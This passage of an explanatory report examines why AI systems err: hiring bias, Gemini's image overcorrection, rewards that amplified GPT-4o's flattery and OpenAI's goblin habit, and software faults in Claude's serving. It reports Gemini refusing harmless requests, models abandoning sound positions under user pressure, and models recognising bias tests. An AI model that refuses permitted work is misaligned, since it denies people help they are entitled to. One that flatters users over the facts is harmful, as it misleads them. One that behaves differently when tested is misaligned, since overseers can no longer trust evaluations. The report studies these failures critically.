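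Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) stated each candidate's group explicitly in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, which covered 29 models and 177 occupations. The table shows how much more or less often post-trained models selected members of each group than otherwise identical candidates, next to the results of earlier experiments with human employers.

| Candidate | Human employers | Post-trained models |
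|---|---|---|
| Black rather than White | −32% | +9% |
| Female rather than male | +4% | +13% |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | −41% | −6% |

Across ten pairs of pretrained and post-trained models, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages make the changes look larger than they are because the pretrained models hardly responded to anything in the applications. Post-training also increased the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%, making the models more sensitive to nearly everything, including the candidate's group.

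Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the penalty on disability. In OLMo 3's post-training safety examples, text that argues for a group's equality mentions disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This gap is consistent with the penalty, but a proper test would add the missing examples and retrain the model.

The latest audit of current models found much less bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency care to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Only the applicants' names signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect. For lending and emergency care, the ranking tests were too imprecise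 to rule out a small demographic penalty.

Both this audit and the study by Gao and colleagues used names, which signal a group more weakly than stating it does, and neither tested disability. Models may also show less bias when they detect a test. When asked, without any hint, what an obvious bias test was for, the five models identified it as a bias test 89% of the time. They rated its candidates equally, but they also gave equal ratings to otherwise identical applications that differed only in a hobby, so the equal ratings don't show that the models were suppressing a bias.

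A model that treats job applicants alike can still leave groups out when it invents people. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an Indian study of hiring systems, asked models to make up names for people in various jobs. Surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes appeared less often than other surnames. Women were rare among the orthopaedic surgeons but made up most of the obstetricians. An employer could see no bias in its screening results and still use the same model to write training materials that omit these groups.

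### Google's overcorrection

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that Gemini had produced racially diverse groups when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers and had added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers.

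Google explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) that it had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

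By this account, Google's correction was a root cause of the historical errors. More random sampling wouldn't have fixed them, because the system favored variety when the request called for accuracy. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed the image model or the software that passed requests to it, so outsiders can't tell which part needed repair.

### Biased compared with what?

Google's mistake was easy to recognise because historical records show what the Founding Fathers looked like. There is no such record to determine the gender of a fictional doctor. In the United States, 46% of doctors are women, but suppose that women make up only 30% of the doctors in a model's training text.

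| Target | Women per 100 fictional doctors | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Match the training text | 30 | The text under-represents women |
| Match today's US workforce | 46 | It carries existing inequality into fiction and doesn't fit other countries or periods |
| Show equal numbers | 50 | It would misrepresent occupations such as carpentry |

A model that meets one of these targets misses the other two. *FinGPT* (2023) reports that a Finnish language model's predictions of workers' genders broadly matched national statistics. The paper still calls this bias and warns against naively using such models for hiring. Gadhia and colleagues compare their results with US labour statistics but say that models needn't match those statistics.

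*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that can steer a model towards either an even split or real employment figures, depending on what the developer specifies. Raising the temperature is a poor substitute because, by the formula above, moving from 30% women to 46% would take a temperature of about 5, which would also make the rest of the story incoherent.

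Treating everyone alike is a separate target because it concerns decisions about individuals. A hiring system meets it if changing only the applicant's group never changes the result, regardless of the mix of people the same model puts in its stories. This isn't always the right standard, since a patient's sex can be medically relevant. Wang and colleagues also point out that American disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, not merely identical treatment.

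An airline might want its recruitment brochure to show a larger share of women pilots than it currently has, and want gender to make no difference when it screens applications. Neither aim follows from the training data, so someone at the airline has to set both before anyone can test whether the system is biased.

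## How do training rewards lead to unsuitable advice and odd habits?

The airline could train its assistant on customers' ratings, rewarding it for every thumbs-up. Customers probably like being told that they don't need a visa, so the training might make that answer more common whether or not it is true. This is the simplest case of the rival explanation, that a model makes some errors because training rewarded them. Benchmark scores that favour guessing and raters who prefer familiar text are milder cases.

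### What a reward does to a probability

In reinforcement learning, developers usually limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. The aim is to maximise

average reward − β × drift

where drift measures how much the new probabilities of the outputs differ from the old ones (the technical name is KL divergence), and β sets the price of drifting. The best possible solution is

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

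where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.5 and an output with a probability of 1% earns one point more than every other output. Its weight grows by a factor of exp(2), or 7.39, from 0.01 to 0.0739. The other outputs keep their combined weight of 0.99, so the new probability is 0.0739 / 1.0639, or about 7%. With the same one-point advantage, an output that starts at 50% rises to 88%. Real training only approximates this solution.

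A feature can spread even if the developer never meant to reward it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that a feature becomes more common exactly when outputs with it have a higher average value of exp(reward / β) than outputs without it. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here.) A reward for playful writing will therefore also promote any word that happens to be more common in the playful answers it scores highly.

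### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but it didn't find this alarming. Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and the company looked for the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, describes these events.

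At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which partly explains the difference. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for writing in the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", this reward was higher for the outputs containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

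The habit also spread beyond the personality. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet as mentions rose under those instructions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. A second route may have helped. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for further training, so a tic that one round of training rewards can enter the examples for the next. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5, along with too many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

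OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to its coding agent, Codex.

This is unusually good evidence about what caused a habit. Outsiders who suspect a reward can normally see only the finished model, but OpenAI could inspect the reward itself, compare its scores on the same task, and follow the habit through training. Mentions of goblins are also a useful marker because they are easy to count and few requests call for them.

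This still doesn't prove that the reward caused most of the rise. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without the reward. The reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets, but that figure doesn't measure how strongly it favoured them. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that change removed the personality's instructions and left the trained model unchanged, so the fall is evidence about the instructions rather than the reward. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI understood the problem, so its goblin mentions could have come from the reused examples, the reward, or both.

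### A flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, a change in rewards was part of a more serious failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users more than the facts justified. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

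Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a more specific explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

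A modest change in how reward signals are weighted can make training favor flattery over candor. In a made-up example, the main signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the main signal has 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. With β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, training would produce the candid answer 98% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second.

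OpenAI's standard tests before the release looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as wrong. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had gone into the reward. If people tend to approve of flattery, both the trial and the reward will favour it.

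By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring the old version undid every change at once, so it can't show which ones mattered. OpenAI writes only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Its two accounts also aren't fully consistent. In the first, OpenAI says it was already using thumbs ratings to teach its models, so the change must have been an extra signal or a heavier weight, and OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted the signals.

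### Testing the reward separately

Shapira and colleagues tested the suspected mechanism on public reward models, the programs that score replies in place of human raters during training. They had a model answer factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer, writing 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got the higher average score.

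They then drew several answers to each question from an ordinary model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement, and less so where it favoured correction. This isolates the effect of the reward better than OpenAI's accounts do, because the model stayed the same and only the number of answers drawn changed. It also shows that rewards in general aren't the problem, since on most of these questions the reward favoured the truth.

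The bias presumably starts with the people whose comparisons of answers train the reward model. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that it is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer answers that repeat it.

### Do people want to be flattered?

Training on user ratings can only produce flattery if users rate flattery highly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that users do. The researchers recruited 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing version became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its answers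 as better, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again.

The same study measured how readily 11 models endorsed users' behaviour. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. (The paper's headline is that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans". This seems to be a gap in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and no percentage increase on zero is possible.)

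Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants stated which way they leaned before making choices in tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings was about a fifth of a standard deviation smaller among those who talked to it than among those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. The narrowing almost disappeared when the experimenters made the chatbot more sycophantic, so sycophancy did have an effect, but it offset useful information rather than leading people astray.

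The two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed with users to one that disapproved, but did not include a group without a chatbot. The tasks also differ, because a chatbot can give an investor new information about risk but has only one party's account of a quarrel.

The studies' findings differ more on what users reward. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already sycophantic. Perhaps people like agreement up to a point that current models have already reached. That would fit another of their findings. All 102 other models they tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but models haven't become more sycophantic since 2024.

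Ratings from real users point towards Cheng and colleagues' view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which Claude might undermine a user's judgement, for example by dictating what to do in a personal matter. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The paper also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Anthropic reports that severe cases were rare, occurring in roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject.

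### How often current models give in

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight recent models over five messages, for example to approve a misleading use of test data. The models failed in 26% to 64% of the conversations, usually by abandoning a sound position even though the user offered no new evidence. Nearly all of the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

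These rates are higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers wrote two versions of every scenario and, where they could, kept one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports much less sycophancy in real conversations. It covers about 38,000 requests for personal advice from March and April. Anthropic's automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user didn't.

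Pulipaka and colleagues also varied the system prompt. One version told the models to put accuracy first, and another asked for accuracy together with warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. The table gives failure rates for two of the models. "Cold" means the model ignored, distorted or overrode what the user had told it.

| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash, cold | GPT-6 Astra, sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra, cold |
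|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The third prompt has an advantage because the researchers tuned it on the same scoring rules. Still, a few paragraphs of instructions removed most of the sycophancy without any retraining. The models could still give the better answer, and the rewards mainly affected what they do by default. The airline can't change those rewards, but it can quickly change its system prompt.

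### Advice to people who are ill or unhappy

Agreeable errors could do the most damage in health and emotional advice, but there is less evidence about the role of rewards there. The best controlled experiment is in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real chatbot conversations, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer tone while keeping the content, and trained five models on the result.

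The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold tone, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth caused the extra errors, not the additional training itself.

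The experiment shows that training towards a pleasant manner can damage medical accuracy. A reward for pleasantness might well do the same, but that is an inference, because the warmth in the experiment came from example answers and not from a reward.

Anthropic came closer to testing a reward on emotional advice. It built artificial conversations about relationships in which the user pushes back, had Claude write two replies to each, and used a second copy of Claude to grade how well each reply followed the company's constitution. Claude Opus 4.7, which had this training, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a difficult test of relationship advice, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic makes no causal claim because much else changed between the two models. Neither study ran a direct test, which would mean training one model twice with different weights on user ratings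 and comparing the advice each version gives to patients.

Training rewards can't explain all bad medical advice. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, many participants left out symptoms or didn't act on a correct suggestion. A better reward would help with those failures only if it taught the model to ask more questions.

### Do rewards only select what was already there?

A defender of the pretraining explanation can point out that the formula multiplies old probabilities, so an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. People flatter each other and write about goblins, and a model learns both from their text. On this view, the reward only selects among behaviors the model has already learned.

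This is correct, and it is a real limit for long or very specific outputs. An output with a probability of one in a billion would need a reward advantage of more than ten points, at a β of 0.5, to reach 50%. But this doesn't make the reward a minor cause. A habit that is a curiosity in 1% of answers becomes a nuisance at 7%. If the developer then trains again from the new model, with the same reward and with drift measured from the new starting point, the habit reaches 36%, and after a third round 80%. Reusing outputs as training examples, as OpenAI did, can have a similar effect, although nobody has published numbers for the goblins.

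Pretraining matters mainly because it affects how sure the model is. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the shift towards agreement is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability of agreeing, so it nearly disappears if the model is almost certain to correct the user. A customer who needs a visa might write, "I don't need a visa for ten days, do I?" If the rule is well known and the model would wrongly agree only 0.1% of the time, an extra reward point for agreeing raises this to 0.7%. If the rule is obscure and the model is evenly split, the same point raises the error rate from 50% to 88%.

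The gap in knowledge and the reward are both root causes of those extra errors. The airline can fill the gap by putting the official page into the prompt, which should make the model more certain and leave less for the reward to amplify. The developer can stop rewarding agreement, which would help even when the airline has forgotten to include a country's visa page.

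## How many failures come from the software around the model?

A chatbot's answers can get worse even when nobody has retrained the model. Other software controls which server handles a request, what text reaches the model, how long the model may reason and how its scores become words. The second rival explanation is that faults in this software cause many of the errors people blame on the model. Anthropic has published two investigations that show how this can happen. It is harder to establish how often it happens, because the evidence comes from collections of incidents, and each collection leaves out a lot.

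### Three faults in August 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. A user who reached a wrong server tended to stay on it, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

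The second fault corrupted the choice of tokens. On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the text. Some answers to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The third fault could drop the most likely token. In the toy vocabulary with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, dropping the first token raises the other two to about 73% and 27%. If the first token was the right one, every draw will be wrong at any temperature.

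This fault had a long history. Claude's models compute probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the calculation could therefore identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a worse fault in the fast, approximate method used to find the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault could also appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

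Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault only for Claude Haiku 3.5. It believes the fault may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic reports what percentage of requests were misrouted, but not how many of those got a wrong answer. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally got 10% of requests wrong and every misrouted request got a wrong answer, which surely overstates the damage. Misrouting would then account for about 7% of all wrong answers in early August and 59% in the worst hour. The share of errors that come from software can therefore change greatly within a month, even for a single model.

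### Three changes in spring 2026

Anthropic published the second investigation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026. This time the causes were three changes to Claude Code and related products. Developers who called the same models directly were unaffected, which is good evidence that the models hadn't changed.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored the high default.

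On 26 March, Anthropic changed its software to delete the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, to make the session cheaper to resume, but a bug repeated it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model could keep working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

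On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

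The 3% figure is weaker evidence than the bug. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores normally vary, and anyone who tests many prompt lines on many evaluations will find some drops by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but the result still comes from one evaluation. Anthropic also says the instruction hurt quality in combination with other changes to the prompt.

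Only the second of these changes was a bug in the ordinary sense. The lower effort setting worked as intended, and the length instruction shortened answers as it was meant to. In both cases, the company misjudged what users would lose.

### Why both looked like random decline

In both episodes, each problem affected different users at different times. Anthropic writes that the 2025 faults together "looked like random, inconsistent degradation". At first it couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. A user who tried the same request again might get a good answer and reasonably blame the earlier bad one on chance.

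Ordinary tests are poor at detecting a fault that affects few requests. Suppose the misrouting cut accuracy from 80% to 40% on the 0.8% of requests it affected. Average accuracy would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points, while a test with 1,000 questions can easily be off by 2.5 points by chance. A test run on correctly configured servers would miss the fault altogether. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not change the final score. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made examples harder to find.

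In 2026, the deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so short tests never triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find the cause.

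Users' reports were essential both times. Anthropic credits people who described specific changes or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. For the compiler fault, engineers wrote a small program that gave wrong results on TPUs but correct ones on ordinary processors. For the length instruction, they removed only that instruction and reran the tests, which is the kind of evidence needed to establish a root cause.

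Anthropic's accounts are strong evidence that software alone can make a good model's answers worse, even though the company investigated itself and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to present a decline in quality as a set of problems it has solved. But the accounts include embarrassing details, such as the removal of a workaround the company needed, and the dates and mechanisms are consistent with each other.

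Such faults are also easier to trace than many others. Each of these began on a particular day, so engineers could look for what had changed and undo it. By contrast, when a model makes up a birthday, there is usually no earlier version of the system that got it right.

### A count of 150 incidents

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) sorted 150 incidents from working systems to find out which faults are common. They took 97 from the public postmortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, which developers use to connect models to other software. The other 53 came from businesses that the paper doesn't name.

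Two researchers separately recorded where each failure began, how it spread and how someone detected it. They then grouped the failures into 23 kinds under five headings.

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25% | The search index is out of date or no longer matches the queries |
| Generation | 31 | 21% | The model hallucinates when the retrieved text is poor |
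| Tools | 29 | 19% | One slow tool holds up the rest of the system |
| Orchestration (deciding which component runs next) | 28 | 19% | The system retries a failed step endlessly |
| Integration (passing data between components) | 24 | 16% | A value changes type on the way |

In one of the retrieval failures, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's search index with a new embedding model, but the software kept converting users' questions with the old one. The search still returned its usual number of documents, but most were irrelevant, and the language model turned them into fluent answers. Nobody noticed for nine days, until a user complained. Across the collection, 51% of incidents were silent like this one and took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

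The table doesn't establish that 79% of failures begin outside the model, because of how the incidents were selected. Each incident had to involve at least two AI components working together, have a documented root cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to an engineer. These criteria exclude cases where a chatbot without search or tools invents a birthday, as well as wrong answers that nobody investigated. The open-source incidents also come largely from projects built to connect components, so many of them unsurprisingly concern connections.

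The generation heading also covers more than the model's own errors. Its most common kind, hallucination after poor retrieval, makes up about 12 of the 31 incidents. Paul and Nandy sort failures by where they began, and by that rule most of these 12 arguably belong under retrieval. Moving them all would give retrieval 50 incidents and generation 19. Such an incident may have two root causes, since either better documents or a model that declined to answer from bad ones would have prevented the error, but the table lists each incident under only one heading.

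Even a random sample of this size would be too small to rank the five headings. If all five were equally common, each would have about 30 incidents, and chance would often produce differences as large as those in the table (the chi-squared statistic is 3.5, below the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level).

The researchers report an agreement of 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

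kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people assigning five headings of these sizes at random would agree about 20% of the time. If the 0.84 refers to the five headings, the researchers agreed on about 87% of the incidents. They reached that figure only after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it is weak evidence of how often a newcomer with the same reports would choose the same headings.

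One anecdote in the paper also casts doubt on the underlying reports. A confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, failed a check for exact equality, and silently removed 23% of the results. Both languages normally store such numbers in a 64-bit format, in which these two numerals represent the same value, so the check should have passed. Something may well have gone wrong in that system, but almost certainly not for the reason given. The paper gives no source for the incident. This matters because the study relies on documented root causes being correct.

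Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their enterprise incidents come from a few organisations and that their open-source incidents come disproportionately from LangChain and LlamaIndex, so the percentages describe only this collection. Engineers can still use the list of failures to decide what to check.

### Other collections, other answers

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) had far better access, using Microsoft's internal records and its engineers' discussions to study incidents there from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the serious incidents with a detailed analysis, the researchers attributed 27.2% to infrastructure such as worn-out chips, 24.5% to configuration, 21.5% to bugs in code, 14.1% to how customers used the service and 12.7% to mistakes by operators.

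These shares add up to 100% without a category for the model, but the models may still have made mistakes. Only 14.5% of the incidents involved invalid output, and the rest were slow services or failed deployments. Automatic monitors are unlikely to report a model that confidently gives a wrong visa rule, because the error doesn't slow the service down. The study's categories also reflect an engineer's view of who has to act. When a customer's prompt led to unexpected output, engineers might advise the customer to change the prompt, while someone studying how models cope with rewording could call the same event a weakness of the model.

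How an incident was fixed is also not a reliable guide to its cause. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of these incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by fixing code. They often found it quicker to return to an earlier version or change a setting. In 19.7% of cases the service recovered by itself.

Microsoft's monitors also missed many of the problems. People, including customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Chen and colleagues say it was often users who found invalid output, so an error that no user recognises is unlikely to appear in incident records like this one.

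*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) examined 283 cases, mostly from news coverage, and kept those in which the technology itself had failed. It deliberately excluded failures of infrastructure and surroundings. That was reasonable for a paper about AI products that don't work, but its cases can't be used to estimate how often the surrounding software is to blame.

### How the AI Incident Database records causes

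The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, based on news stories, court documents and other public reports. According to its *List of taxonomies*, outside groups contribute the schemes for classifying incidents. The scheme most concerned with technical causes is called Goals, Methods and Failures.

Pittaras and McGregor (2022) note in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* that outsiders seldom know the exact cause. Their scheme uses what news reports usually include to infer what they usually leave out. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, then uses earlier incidents with the same goal and some technical knowledge to infer which methods the system probably used. Earlier incidents with similar goals and methods then help to suggest the technical failure. The annotator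 marks each label "known" or "potential" and attaches the passage of the report that supports it.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the airline's assistant gave a customer the wrong visa rule. An annotator could record "chatbot" as a known goal and "transformer", the usual design for language models, as a potential method. For the failure, the annotator might choose "misinformation generation hazard" or "limited dataset", based on earlier chatbot incidents. If the real cause was a bug that cut off the official page, the annotator would not learn this from the newspaper or the earlier incidents.

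This procedure is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, and annotators mark which labels are uncertain. In the first 41 incidents, about half of all labels were only "potential". But the failure labels are poorly suited to statistics, because each annotator consults earlier annotators' labels. If early annotators blamed biased data for errors in face recognition, later ones will tend to do the same. Incidents also had an average of 3.78 failure labels each, so the labels can't be counted as separate incidents.

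The labels also cover only a small part of the database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 188 of more than 750 incidents had these labels. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). Unless annotators have labelled many more since 2024, coverage has dropped from about 25% to about 12%.

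The labelled incidents mostly predate the boom in chatbots. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known goals are autonomous driving, with 37 incidents, and face recognition, with 24. Chatbots have 18. The most common known failure is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, ahead of "unsafe exposure or access" with 47. Generalisation failure is close to distribution shift, where use differs from training. At most, these figures suggest that distribution shift is often a plausible diagnosis in a collection with many driving and face recognition incidents. They don't show that it is the leading cause of AI errors, or why a language model gives a bad answer today.

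### What the records leave out

Several papers from 2026 describe how little these records contain. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) finds that most entries in the AI Incident Database hold only basic facts, such as the date, the system and who was harmed. People are inconsistent about filling in the optional fields for causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that no scheme covers the whole database. It also says that to explain an incident, an investigator needs logs of what users and agents did and records of changes to the design, permissions and safeguards. In the August 2025 faults, for example, only someone who knew about the change on 29 August could make sense of the sudden increase in misrouting.

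Agents need still more detail, because a failure depends on what the agent was allowed to do. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 public disclosures about agents and similar systems. The sources didn't establish the agent's level of access to tools in any of them. In 390 cases they didn't say whether a safeguard had worked. More than half of the records, 285, came from security researchers who disclosed a weakness or demonstrated an attack, and only five of these involved real harm. One researcher's website supplied so many of the records that leaving it out raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31% in the paper's main group of 336. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes and can't give failure rates. (They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.)

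Better reporting would fill only some of these gaps. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to outsiders from facts that nobody can recover. A company may not have kept the text that its customer's software put into the prompt, or the logs may be damaged. Establishing a cause also requires knowing what would have happened without the suspected cause, and it may be impossible to rerun the system as it was. Even companies with a legal duty to report would therefore sometimes be unable to give a cause.

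### Are most errors structural?

People sometimes claim that most AI errors are "structural", meaning that they come from how the whole system is built and not from the model. To support this claim, a count would have to represent errors in general, and reported incidents don't. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how much people use a system, how often it causes harm and how likely anyone is to report the harm. For a particular cause, this becomes

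recorded incidents = number of uses × rate of errors from that cause × chance that someone reports the error and identifies the cause

The last factor differs greatly between causes. In a made-up example, the surrounding software causes 20 of every 100 errors and the model causes the other 80. The table shows what two collections would contain.

| Collection | Chance of recording a software error | Chance of recording a model error | Software's apparent share |
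|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' postmortems | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| News reports | 1% | 4% | 6% |

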